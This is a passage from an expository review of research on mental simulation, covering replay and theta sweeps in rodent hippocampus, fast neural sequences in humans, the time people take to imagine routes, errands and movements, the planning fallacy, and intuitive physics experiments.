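Replay often fails to match what the animal does next. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, cite experiments in which replay did not favour the present goal, and others in which it over-represented rewarding or otherwise memorable experiences or was biased away from paths the animal had taken recently. In the bats, only 11% of forward replays happened close to the take-off of the replayed flight in both place and time. Even Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed as often at the home well, where they could not know the location of the next chocolate, as they did elsewhere, and the replays at the home well matched their next path less closely.

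Zhou and colleagues explain such findings with a computer model that treats replay as a kind of remembering. The model links each place to a context, a blend of the places visited so far, weighted towards the most recent. Suppose a rat runs from A through B and C to chocolate at D. When it reaches C, the context still contains traces of A and B, so the model links C to both. The model forms links faster for new or rewarding places. If the rat later rests at A, the surroundings bring back A and its context, which makes B a likely next memory. B's context makes C likely, and the chain may reach D. The model picks each place at random, with stronger links making a place more likely, and has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step. It also becomes less likely to start a replay at places it has practised heavily, so more replays start at neglected places.

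The model never computes which action would be best. Yet its replays tend to start where the animal is resting, favour rewarded places, run both forwards and backwards, and sometimes trace routes the animal has never taken. Zhou and colleagues used the same parameters in every simulation, which makes the result more impressive, though they aimed to reproduce general patterns rather than exact measurements.

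The change in Pfeiffer and Foster's replays when the rat was not going home is probably the hardest finding to explain as memory. They argue that simple models of remembered routes cannot easily explain this change or the new combinations of start and finish. They allow that a model might explain some of it if the context included the current goal.

A replay that does not match the next choice might also be planning for a later one. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) builds on a theory by Mattar and Daw in which each replayed step updates the stored value of an action, so that the animal can later choose quickly without a rollout. In this theory, the most useful updates come first, and an update's usefulness is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much the update would improve the choice at a given place, and need is roughly how much the animal can expect to be there. An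 update that would gain a rat 2 drops of chocolate at a junction it has a 50% chance of reaching has an expected benefit of 1 drop. It should come before an update that would gain 5 drops at a junction the rat has a 10% chance of reaching, which has an expected benefit of half a drop.

Antonov and Dayan extend the theory to animals that are uncertain about their surroundings. In one of their examples, one option is known to pay out 51% of the time, while another is expected to pay out 50% of the time but might be much better or worse. Trying the uncertain option has an extra benefit because the animal can keep choosing it if it turns out to be better. Replaying a neglected path could therefore help the animal prepare to explore it.

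Zhou and colleagues dispute Mattar and Daw's theory that the expected benefit determines what the brain replays. They object that the brain would have to know how much an update would help before making it. They add that the theory predicts that replay will always favour the present goal, which experiments contradict. Both sides accept that replay helps animals behave well later, since better memories also lead to better choices.

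### Theta sweeps that point to the goal

The evidence on theta sweeps has also become more complicated. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) linked them to where a rat is heading, but on most tracks a rat faces its goal and runs towards it, so a sweep ahead of the rat is also a sweep towards the goal. Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from the Honeycomb maze, where the two directions can differ. A rat waits on a platform for about 10 seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them, repeating this until it reaches the goal. It often has to move sideways or away from the goal, and it tends to turn around while it waits.

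Across 137,651 sweeps in five rats, the direction of the goal influenced sweep direction strongly, the direction of movement moderately, and the direction of the head weakly. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards relative to its movement. In sessions where the goal changed, sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. In the five seconds before a choice, sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently if the rat went on to choose correctly. This was still true after Yu and colleagues accounted for rats making more mistakes far from the goal.

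These sweeps clearly do more than extend the rat's current movement, but they seem to work more like a compass needle than like rollouts of the available actions. While the rat waited, it could not know which two platforms would rise, so it could not yet compare them. The direction of the sweeps also had no significant relation to the direction in which the rat moved next. Pointing in the right direction would still be useful, because once the platforms rose, the rat could step onto the one that lay closer to that direction.

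Yu and colleagues interpret the sweeps as a basis for planning during navigation. Their computer model reproduces the sweeps by sending a signal about the goal's direction into a simulated hippocampus, so it does not explain how the brain works out that direction. The link between the sweeps and correct choices is a correlation, and distraction might cause both poorly aligned sweeps and poor choices.

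In the same recordings, when the rats stopped moving, their replays also headed for the goal and resembled the theta sweeps more than the paths the rats had taken before. This matters to the dispute over replay because a memory account would have to explain it without assuming that replays copy past journeys. The model by Zhou and colleagues may be able to do so.

### Fast sequences in people

There is rarely a medical reason to place electrodes inside a person's brain, so most of the human evidence comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG). An MEG scanner records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It can track changes in that activity from one millisecond to the next, but it locates their source much less precisely.

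In *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues (2016) scanned 12 people as they planned routes through six pictures. From each picture, the choices "up" and "down" led to two other pictures, and each picture added or subtracted up to 5 pence. Two randomly chosen pictures also reversed the sign of the total so far, so a route that had paid well on one trial could lose money on the next. People had up to a minute to plan four moves, with no picture on the screen.

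A computer program had first learned the pattern of brain activity that each picture produced. It identified the right picture up to 54% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. When the researchers applied it to the planning period, they found the patterns following one another about 40 milliseconds apart, in runs of up to four pictures lasting about 120 milliseconds. The runs followed the permitted moves in reverse, from later pictures to earlier ones.

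Their temporal compression depends on what counts as the original event. When people carried out their moves, one picture took 350 milliseconds to fade into the next, which gives a compression factor of 9. A whole step, including the time to show the money won or lost, took 1 to 4 seconds, which gives a factor of about 25 to 100.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found no sign that the sequences determined the plan. The moves people chose did not appear in the sequences more strongly than the moves they rejected, and stronger sequences were not associated with higher earnings. With 12 people and such a faint signal, the study could have missed a real link. Other researchers inserted artificial sequences into an MEG recording made at rest, and their method could detect the sequences only if they occurred more than once a second.

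Later experiments have connected fast sequences more closely to decisions. Kuperwajs and colleagues put the interval between states at 40 to 200 milliseconds. In one task, sequences after a reward ran backwards through experiences other than the latest one, with 160 milliseconds between states, and helped people learn the values of actions. In a separate planning task, the sequences ran forwards. So people may use the same kind of activity both to update values and to plan ahead, which would resemble the range of functions proposed for replay in rats.

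It is less certain that the human sequences come from the hippocampus. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained their program on responses to pictures, so it probably detected activity in visual areas. *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, by He, Wang and colleagues, links planning sequences to ripples in the hippocampus. It uses recordings from inside the brains of 28 patients with epilepsy who solved Lego-like puzzles.

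### A slower process, one step at a time

*Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (Vikbladh and colleagues, 2024) reports another MEG experiment, which found a much slower process. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail. People memorised a one-way loop of nine objects, each a vehicle, an animal or a fruit, and each yellow, green or red. They then decided whether to accept offers such as "start at the taxi, collect animals, stop at red". Each animal on the way earned them 2 points and any other object lost them 1, so a stretch with two animals and one fruit was worth 3 points. The starting object and the rules varied from offer to offer, and people had to work through the loop in their heads to find out what each offer was worth.

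The researchers compared trials that began at neighbouring points on the loop, so they did not need to recognise the brain pattern for each object. If the frog comes straight after the taxi, someone who starts at the taxi and simulates one object at a time will reach the frog one step later than someone who starts at the frog. Both then go through the same objects in the same order, so brain activity in the taxi trials should resemble activity in the frog trials, but with a constant delay.

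They found such a delay in people whose choices suggested that they were planning, and Kuperwajs and colleagues put it at about 800 milliseconds per state. Three steps at that pace take 2.4 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for the fast sequences. The slow process is probably closer to people's conscious experience of planning. The signals came from a region that includes the hippocampus. When the same people returned a week later, they planned better, and signs of step-by-step simulation had grown stronger in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

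Chen and colleagues trained an artificial network on the same task. It learned to query a separate world model about one object after another, and moved to the next object on the loop 97% of the time. Its internal activity showed the same kind of delay, which confirms that step-by-step simulation can produce the pattern the researchers found in people.

The people in the scanner went through consequences in order, as a rollout requires. But the loop offered only one route, so they had a single future to accept or reject. The experiment did not test whether people simulate several routes and compare them. No one yet knows whether the fast and slow processes play different roles in planning.

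### Testing whether the sequences cause the choice

Decoding can show which places or objects the brain represented, in what order and how fast, and whether this predicted the choice, but not that the choice would have been different without the sequence. For example, a rat might choose a goal in another part of its brain, and that decision might then produce both a replay of the route and the movement along it. The replay would predict the path without having helped select it.

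To find out, researchers have to change the sequences and see whether the choices change. In experiments that Pfeiffer and Foster review, researchers disrupted ripples by electrically stimulating the hippocampus whenever they detected one. Doing this during sleep impaired learning. Doing it in awake rats impaired working memory, such as remembering which arm they had just visited, but not their memory for things that stayed the same from trial to trial. So ripples do affect behaviour, but this method disrupts them whatever they represent, and a rat that makes mistakes afterwards may still be able to compare the options but have forgotten where it has been.

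*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a working hippocampus could still take new paths to a goal that stayed in the same place. The hippocampus may matter more when the goal keeps changing, as it did for Pfeiffer and Foster's rats, which had to learn a new home well every day.

A more selective experiment would decode each replay as it began and interrupt only those heading for the left arm. A control condition would interrupt the same number of replays heading elsewhere. If interrupting the left-arm replays made the rat choose that arm less often, or choose it regardless of what was at the end, those replays would have contributed to the decision. If its choices stayed the same, the replays were probably not needed for that decision, though they might still have helped the rat remember the maze.

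## People imagining a walk or an errand

Conscious imagination is easier to time than a brain signal, because people can press a key when they start and finish imagining something. By this measure, people usually imagine a journey or an errand in less time than it would take to do. In one experiment they imagined routes about two and a half times as fast as they travelled them, and in another they relived everyday events about eight times as fast as they had happened. This doesn't hold for single movements like reaching for a target, which usually takes at least as long to imagine as to do.

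### Imagining a route through a virtual city

In *Mental simulation of routes during navigation involves adaptive temporal compression*, Arnold, Iaria and Ekstrom (2016) had people learn their way around a virtual city, then imagine each trip before making it. Their analysis notebook, *Temporal Compression Study*, covers 28 people with ten routes each in the main condition. The researchers removed the quarter of trips with the most wasted time, on which people had probably got lost. The remaining trips took an average of 35.8 seconds to travel and 14.4 seconds to imagine. On average, an imagined trip lasted 42% as long as the real one, a temporal compression of 2.39.

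Part of that figure comes from inefficient travel. One of the researchers navigated every route by the quickest way, and the best times averaged about 24 seconds. People imagined the routes only about 1.7 times as fast as that. They probably hesitated and took wrong turns on the real trips but left these out of the imagined ones.

Compression was higher, at 3.57, in a group that travelled at 4 virtual metres a second instead of 6. In a group that travelled at 8 metres a second it was 2.83, which did not differ reliably from the main condition. Arnold and colleagues conclude that people adapt their compression to the speed of travel. But the averages for all trips, including those on which people got lost, suggest that the time people spend imagining a route only partly follows their travel speed. The slow group took 51% longer than the fast group to travel the routes, but only 22% longer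 to imagine them. Within each group, the trips that took longer to travel also took longer to imagine, so people were not spending a fixed time on each route.

### Imagining an errand before running it

A virtual city leaves out most of what happens on an errand. In *The temporal compression of events during episodic future thinking*, Jeunehomme, Leroy and D'Argembeau (2020) timed 32 people on two real errands around a university in Liège. On one errand, people bought a postcard and chose a leaflet from a display. On the other, they bought a drink and asked at a reception desk when the building closed. Each person relived one errand after running it and imagined the other before running it. For each stage, they saw pictures of its beginning and end, then closed their eyes and imagined everything in between in as much detail as possible. A wearable camera recorded how long the stages really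 took, one to two minutes on average.

People compressed future events more than past ones, and walks more than actions such as buying the postcard. The difference between future and past was fairly small and only just statistically significant. When people described what had gone through their minds, they also reported fewer separate moments per minute for future events than for past ones, and this difference was much clearer. A moment might be leaving the coffee shop, passing a man outside, or crossing the road.

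Yet people spent longer on each moment of the future, about 3.4 seconds compared with 2.8 for the past. Imagining a walk can still take less time than remembering one if it includes fewer moments. For example, someone who remembers a 90-second walk as six moments of 2.8 seconds each takes about 17 seconds, a compression of 5.4. If the same person imagines a similar walk as four moments of 3.4 seconds each, it takes about 14 seconds, a compression of 6.6.

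An earlier experiment, reported in *The time to remember* (Jeunehomme and D'Argembeau, 2018), measured only memory. Thirty-four students took a 26-minute walk around campus to buy a newspaper, post a letter and have a drink, without knowing that a memory test would follow. Afterwards they relived eight parts of the walk, on average 8.16 times faster than they had happened (95% confidence interval 6.64 to 10.40).

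This figure comes from parts of the campus walk that lasted about three minutes on average, while the 2.39 for virtual routes comes from trips of only about half a minute. People compress longer walks more, so the two figures don't show that people remember over three times as fast as they imagine. In the errand study, where the same people remembered and imagined events of similar length, imagining was slightly faster.

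### Skipping moments

The Liège researchers think people save time mainly by leaving moments out. In *Slices of the past*, D'Argembeau, Jeunehomme and Stawarczyk compare memory to an edited film. One person who had bought a newspaper remembered arriving at the shop door, then picking up the paper, then paying, with nothing in between. People in the same study matched each moment they recalled to a picture from their camera. Successive recalled moments were about 50 seconds apart on average.

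Other results support this explanation. Jeunehomme and D'Argembeau found that compression was lower when people recalled more moments per minute, but did not depend significantly on how much detail each moment contained. D'Argembeau and colleagues also describe a brain-recording experiment in which people replayed short videos in memory faster than they had watched them, but replayed some fragments at the original speed.

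People were more than five times as likely to recall a transition between two activities as any other part of an event. Turns on a walk may play a similar role. In *Human neural dynamics of real-world and imagined navigation*, Seeber, Stangl and colleagues (2025) studied five patients whose brain rhythms strengthened before each turn on a real route, and found similar patterns when the patients imagined the route.

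If people save time by skipping parts of an event, they should save little on short events, which have little to skip. *The Role of Event Number and Duration in Time-Compressed Memory Replay* (Leroy and D’Argembeau, 2025) tested this with videos of people performing continuous actions, such as turning a car jack. Each video showed one, two or three actions, each lasting 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. In each of two experiments, 72 people watched the videos and replayed them in their minds straight afterwards. They took about as long to replay a short action as to watch it, or slightly longer. In the first experiment, replay became shorter than the original when a single action lasted 9 seconds or more. People also replayed an action faster when the video showed two or three actions than when it showed only one.

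Leroy and D'Argembeau suggest that a long action, or a series of them, exceeds the capacity of working memory, which holds information in current use, so part of it never reaches long-term memory. They accept that people might instead store more of it and skip the repetitive parts when they recall it. Working-memory limits during viewing cannot directly explain why people skip parts of an errand when imagining it before they run it. People probably build the imagined errand from general knowledge of how such errands go, which contains few incidental details.

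Participants in all the Liège experiments were asked to imagine as much detail as possible. Someone deciding whether there is time to post a letter before a meeting has no reason to imagine the pavement. So people may well simulate faster when they only need an answer, but none of these experiments measured that.

### Imagining a movement

According to the overview in *Is there symmetry in motor imagery?* by Dahm and Rieger (2016), people also tend to take about as long to imagine making a movement as to make it, and those who move more slowly tend to imagine moving more slowly. Adding a weight to the arm lengthens both real and imagined arm movements.

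Imagined times don't always match real ones. Carrying a load slows imagined walking more than real walking, perhaps because people imagine the weight but not the extra muscular effort that compensates for it. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out in an average. *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal* reports that individuals often underestimated or overestimated how long a sequence of movements would take, and kept the same tendency even after extensive practice at imagining it.

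Even when an imagined movement takes as long as the real one, it may not keep pace throughout. Viviani, Liso and colleagues (2026), in *Differential temporal dynamics in motor imagery shaped by agent type*, showed 28 people videos of simple actions such as pouring coffee, then asked them to imagine doing the actions at the same speed. A tone interrupted them halfway through, and they chose between a picture of the halfway point and one from a quarter of the action earlier or later. They wrongly chose the earlier picture 10% of the time and the later one 58% of the time. They may have been imagining the action too fast, or the imagined action may have continued briefly after the tone.

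In *Reaction time-related compression underlies overestimation of time-constrained reachability*, Tani, Okuuchi and colleagues (2026) compared imagining a movement with judging quickly whether there is time for it. Fourteen people reached for a target on a touchscreen and, separately, imagined doing so. They also saw the target for between 0.1 and 1 second and judged whether they could have reached it in that time. The last row of the table gives the display time at which they answered "possible" in half of the trials.

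| Average time, including the time to react | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| Real reach | 0.63 s | 0.70 s |
| Imagined reach | 0.88 s | 1.03 s |
| Time judged just long enough | 0.32 s | 0.48 s |

In a second experiment, with 26 other people, most of the error came from underestimating the time needed to notice the target and start moving. When people had to react to the target, they judged 0.44 seconds to be enough for a reach that took 0.81 seconds. When the target appeared only as they began to move, they judged 0.36 seconds to be enough for a reach that took 0.42 seconds.

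Tani and colleagues suggest that such judgements draw on an unconscious simulation of the movement, but a person could also make them from a rule of thumb learned through experience. Either way, people misjudged the whole action mainly because they left out its first part, even though it lasted less than a second.

### Predicting a movement before feedback arrives

Deliberate imagery at this speed is too slow to correct a movement already under way. The brain still needs predictions for that, because information from the eyes and muscles arrives late. If visual information takes a tenth of a second to affect the movement, someone moving a hand at one metre a second and relying on vision alone would be correcting for where the hand was 10 centimetres earlier.

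Many theories of motor control therefore include a *forward model*, a transition model for the body. In these theories, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the forward model. The model uses the copy and the latest estimate of the arm's position to predict where the arm will be and what sensory feedback should follow. When the feedback arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction for the same moment and moves its estimate part of the way towards the feedback. For example, if the model predicts that the hand has travelled 30 centimetres, the feedback indicates 28, and the brain gives the difference a weight of 0.4, the new estimate is 29.2. The robot arm controller that simulates the observed state forward by the measured delay also compensates for late feedback.

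In *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (1995), Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan tested this theory by having people move a hand in the dark and then indicate where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had gone. The error grew during roughly the first second of movement and then shrank a little. A mathematical model that combined a forward model with sensory correction reproduced this pattern.

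People find it hard to tickle themselves, supposedly because the brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert tested this explanation in 1999 with a robot that stroked a person's right palm as the person moved a handle with the left hand. Delaying the stroke by a fraction of a second made it feel more ticklish, and longer delays had a stronger effect. This is hard to explain if the brain just weakens all touch during movement without predicting anything in particular.

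A forward model of this kind only has to predict a fraction of a second ahead, and sensory feedback keeps correcting it. Researchers have proposed that motor imagery uses the same model while the brain suppresses the movement. Dahm and Rieger point out that an imagined movement produces no feedback about its progress or results, so the model would go uncorrected during imagery. Its accuracy during a reach is therefore weak evidence that people can accurately imagine a long sequence of actions.

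### When the missing moments matter

Skipping is harmless if nothing important happens in the gaps, but delays often happen there. The *planning fallacy* is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. In another of the experiments, people who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how long earlier work had taken.

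A student who imagines writing each chapter but not falling ill or waiting for comments will expect to finish too early, but skipping parts of an event does not always lead people to underestimate its length. In the errand study, Jeunehomme and colleagues asked people to estimate the length of each stage. People overestimated how long the actions took and were fairly accurate about the walks. Their estimates were higher for future events than for past ones, even though they went through the future ones faster in their minds, so people evidently do not judge an errand's length by how long they spend imagining it. They gave longer estimates when they had imagined more moments per minute, so they may use the number of moments as a guide.

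The length of the task explains only some of the conflict. Jeunehomme and colleagues cite a review which found that people tend to overestimate the duration of everyday events shorter than about five minutes, whereas a thesis takes weeks. But people underestimated how long the touchscreen reaches took, though each lasted less than a second.

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, who wrote that review in 2005, explain the planning fallacy differently. They argue that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and base their predictions on those memories. If so, a person could underestimate a task without simulating it badly, or without simulating it at all. Other findings suggest that leaving out parts of a task does contribute. Kruger and Evans reported in 2004 that people predicted longer times, and underestimated less, when they first listed the parts of a task such as getting ready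 for a date. Memory can also make predictions more accurate. In one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, the underestimation disappeared when people had to relate their past experience to the task ahead.

A person choosing between two plans can get both durations wrong and still pick the faster one, as long as the errors are similar. Skipping is more likely to lead to the wrong choice when it affects one option more than the other. Brunec, Javadi and colleagues (2017) found in *Contracted time and expanded space* that people generally underestimated travel times, and more so when they had to go around an obstacle. Suppose a direct route takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 11. Someone who underestimates the direct route by 10% and the detour by 25% will expect them to take 9 minutes and about 8 minutes, and will choose the detour even though it is slower.

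People can also predict an event correctly and still be wrong about how it will make them feel. In planning terms, their value estimate can be wrong even when their transition model is right. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, university teachers predicted that getting or being denied tenure would affect their happiness for years. Teachers who had already been granted or denied tenure differed much less in happiness than those predictions implied.

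People also seem to make some of these errors because they leave things out of what they imagine. In experiments published by Wilson and colleagues in 2000, football fans predicted how they would feel in the days after their team won or lost. Fans who first described what else they would be doing on a future day made less extreme predictions. The others had apparently imagined the result without the classes, meals and conversations that would follow it.

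Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that people in many experiments predicted how they would feel about an event but later reported how they felt in general, when they might not be thinking about the event. When both questions concerned feelings about the event, people predicted the intensity of those feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the exaggeration also appeared in studies without this ambiguity. Even if Wilson and Gilbert are right, exaggeration need not lead to a bad choice, since a fan who overestimates both the joy of winning and the misery of losing still correctly prefers to win. Exaggeration matters more when someone has to weigh a feeling against other consequences, for example by passing up a good job for fear of how a rejection would feel.

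## People predicting how objects will move and fall

People often need to predict what objects will do, such as whether a pile of plates will topple if they add another. Psychologists call the ability to do this *intuitive physics*. One leading theory is that people use a rough physical model to simulate the scene forward in their heads. People's judgements closely match such a model in some tasks, but in others they make mistakes that a complete simulation could not produce. Psychologists disagree about whether those mistakes refute the theory or just show that people simulate only part of the scene.

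### A noisy physics engine

Video games move objects with a program called a physics engine. It stores the position, shape, weight and speed of every object, calculates what these will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have a mental equivalent, an *intuitive physics engine*. Their model takes the general idea from Craik and adds random noise, because people see only roughly where things are.

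Suppose someone looks at a tower of blocks and wonders whether it will fall. The model shifts each block by a small random amount, to represent uncertainty about its position, and simulates the physics. It then repeats this from the original tower, with new random shifts each time. If the tower collapses in eight runs out of ten, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.8.

Battaglia and colleagues scored each run by the proportion of blocks that fell, then averaged the scores. If six of the ten blocks fall in each of the eight collapses and none fall in the other two runs, the average is 0.48. A tower that loses one of its ten blocks in every run would score 1 by the first method and 0.1 by the second, so the choice of method depends on what people mean by "fall".

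Thirteen people rated the stability of 60 towers, six times each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's when the random shifts were typically about a fifth of a block's shorter side and the tower also received very light pushes. Without noise, the correlation was only 0.64. The noise also explains why people rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, even though it stayed up. Almost any small shift would have brought it down, so nearly all of the noisy runs ended in collapse.

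The same model, with few changes, predicted people's answers to other questions. When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. In another experiment, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. A model that took the weights into account had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements of stability, compared with 0.63 for one that ignored them. People also imagined someone bumping a table covered with red and yellow blocks, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's when they did not know the direction of the bump.

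Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the same judgements from visible features such as the tower's height, without any physics, but these predictions were consistently worse than the simulation's. This makes it less likely that people use a simple rule of thumb, though a better rule might have matched their judgements as well as the simulation did. A correlation shows that people and the model reach similar answers, but they could reach them by different steps.

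People's answers varied between repetitions about as much as they would if each answer came from three to seven mental simulations. If a tower falls in 80% of all possible simulations, it will fall in at least three out of five 94% of the time, so five are usually enough to conclude that it will probably fall. If a fall takes one second and a person has two seconds to answer, simulating five complete falls one after another would require 2.5 times real speed, or less if the person stopped each simulation as soon as the first block began to slide. The experiments did not measure how fast people simulate.

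### Judging two events likelier than one

If people estimate probabilities by counting simulated outcomes, they should avoid the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two events together to be likelier than one of them alone. If a ball lands on the grass in four simulated runs out of ten, it cannot be hit by a cannonball and then land on the grass in five, because every run with both events also includes the landing. The fallacy is well known from verbal problems, most famously one in which most people rate a politically active woman called Linda as likelier to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

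In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found the same error in judgements about moving objects. Sixty people watched clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards its path. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. People saw eight such scenes twice, with other scenes in between. On one viewing they rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and on the other how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. None reported noticing the repetition until the researchers mentioned it.

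On average, participants gave a higher probability in answer to the second question, and 72% of them did so across their eight scenes combined. The table includes two later experiments, with 180 and 100 people.

| Scene | One event | That event and another | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 37.4% | 44.7% | 7.3 |
| The same, with three wordings | 39.4% | 46.5% | 7.2 |
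| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 33.1% | 43.2% | 10.1 |
| One ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 31.0% | 34.7% | 3.7 |
| Still tower with one block of unknown weight | 40.0% | 44.8% | 4.8 |

People might have misread the longer question as "*if* the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is it to land on the grass?", and a higher answer to that would be logical. One of the three wordings therefore mentioned the landing before the hit and asked how likely it was that "both will happen", but the error stayed about the same size.

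People could still be using simulation, despite this result, if they make the runs correctly but convert them into probabilities badly. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention a theory of this sort by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, in which people shift their estimates towards 50%, and shift them further when they have made fewer runs. If the object lands in three of ten runs, the estimate might be 33%, but if it both hits and lands in one of three runs, the estimate might be 40%. Nobody had yet shown that this theory could also explain other findings in intuitive physics.

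*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the conjunction error appeared in some new physical tasks but not in others. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues describe other difficulties for the theory. People in their experiments routinely lost track of which object was which, and often predicted events in the wrong order. A physics engine computes each moment from the one before, so it should not reverse a cause and its effect.

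### Leaving objects out

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. When asked where the sphere will land, people sometimes leave the cannonball still in their simulation because the question doesn't mention it, but they have to simulate its motion when asked about the hit.

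For example, suppose the sphere starts directly above the hole. The cannonball has a 90% chance of hitting the sphere, which then has an 80% chance of landing on the grass if hit and a 10% chance if it falls undisturbed. The probability of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Adding the 1% chance of a miss followed by a landing on the grass gives a total probability of 73% for landing there. A person who ignores the cannonball would answer 10%. If people include it 87% of the time, their average answer is 0.87 × 73% + 0.13 × 10%, or about 65%. That is 7 points lower than their 72% answer for a hit and a landing on the grass together, although no single simulation contained a logical error.

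The 87% figure best fitted the data from 60 people, who judged 15 scenes with different starting positions and cannonball paths. It could mean that 87% of people always included the cannonball, that everyone included it 87% of the time, or something in between. The model predicted that the error would grow as the hit became more direct, and that it would be largest when the sphere started near the hole and smaller when it started farther to either side. Both predictions were correct, and the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.91. Across all 15 scenes, people rated the two events together 6 points lower than the landing alone, as logic requires. In the scenes most like the original ones, they rated the two together 9 points higher.

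This explanation works well for the cannonball scenes. Bass and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, and a model with one adjustable number explained both where the error appeared and how large it was. The model used people's own ratings of the separate probabilities, such as the chance of a hit, so it explains how those ratings fit together but not how people arrived at them. People also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none.

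Partial simulation may not answer the whole objection. It might explain the case of the ball and the backstop, because a person who leaves out the backstop will expect the ball to miss the tube. The still tower is harder to explain this way, because the block of unknown weight holds up other blocks and nobody can simulate the tower without it. People might assume by default that the block is light, and consider a heavy one only when the question mentions it, but Bass and colleagues did not test the tower scenes. Leaving out an object also does not explain why people would reverse the order of two events.

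Defenders of simulation can reasonably argue that people's errors alone do not refute it. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) points out that game engines use shortcuts too, such as drawing an object in fine detail but treating it as a rough solid when calculating collisions. This defence works best when researchers specify the shortcut in advance, because if they could add a new one after every mistake, no experiment could count against the theory.

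### Adding objects only when they matter

A person who simulates only part of a scene needs to know which objects will affect the result. Finding out would seem to require simulating the whole scene, which would make the partial simulation unnecessary. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people avoid this problem by building the model while the simulation runs.

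In one task, people saw a ball above a board of obstacles and predicted where it would land. The "just in time" model starts with only the ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball a short way down, checks the real picture within a distance of about 4% of the scene's width around the ball, and adds any obstacle it finds there. The obstacle then deflects the ball, and the process repeats. The model also gradually forgets obstacles the ball has passed. It saves effort by leaving most of the objects out of each imagined future, unlike players who save effort by no longer following a branch after a large loss.

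To find out which obstacles people had included, the researchers tested their memory. After making a prediction, people saw one obstacle in its real position and in a slightly shifted one, and had to pick the real position. In an experiment with 220 people, the model's predictions of which obstacles they would remember correlated at 0.87 with what they did remember. A rival model, which chooses in advance the set of objects that gives the best prediction for the least memory, did nearly as well, at 0.82.

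A further experiment used obstacles for which the two models make different predictions. Some were sure to deflect the ball but did not change which of five buckets it landed in. The rival model leaves these out for that reason, but a step-by-step simulation has to include them when the ball reaches them. Other obstacles strongly affected the result, but the ball hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the rival's at −0.65.

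The just-in-time model also explained how people plan a route. In 2022 experiments by Ho and colleagues, people planned a path through a maze whose walls stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over them. The model predicted which walls people would uncover with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the rival model.

These results are some of the best evidence that people work through a physical event in order, because people who used a rule to go straight from the picture to the answer would have no reason to remember irrelevant obstacles. Memory is an indirect measure, and people might remember an obstacle because they looked at it for longer, but control experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that looking alone does not explain the pattern. In their tasks, the scene stayed in view, nothing moved except the imagined ball, and only a few objects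 mattered. A method that checks only the area near the imagined ball would probably detect a cannonball coming from the side too late, or not at all.

### One moving object at a time

Both kinds of shortcut reduce the number of objects in the simulation. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) ran nine experiments with 313 people to test how many moving objects people can simulate at once. Participants watched an animated ball bounce until it vanished, continued its motion in their minds, and indicated when it would have reached a set point, such as the ground. Their answers were close to correct for one ball but much worse for two balls bouncing independently.

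The researchers compared people's answers with two models, a parallel one that moves both balls together and a serial one that moves one ball at a time. Suppose one ball would land 1 second after vanishing and the other after 1.5 seconds. At natural speed, the parallel model gives answers at 1 and 1.5 seconds. The simplest serial version finishes with the first ball before it moves the second, so its second answer comes at 2.5 seconds. The serial model fitted people's answers better.

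In other experiments, having to make two responses did not explain people's poor results, and offering them more money did not improve those results. According to Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people did far better when both balls stayed visible until they landed. They also did slightly better when the balls moved in tandem before disappearing, perhaps because they could treat the pair as one object. Ullman, who favours the simulation theory, had expected a limit of three or four objects.

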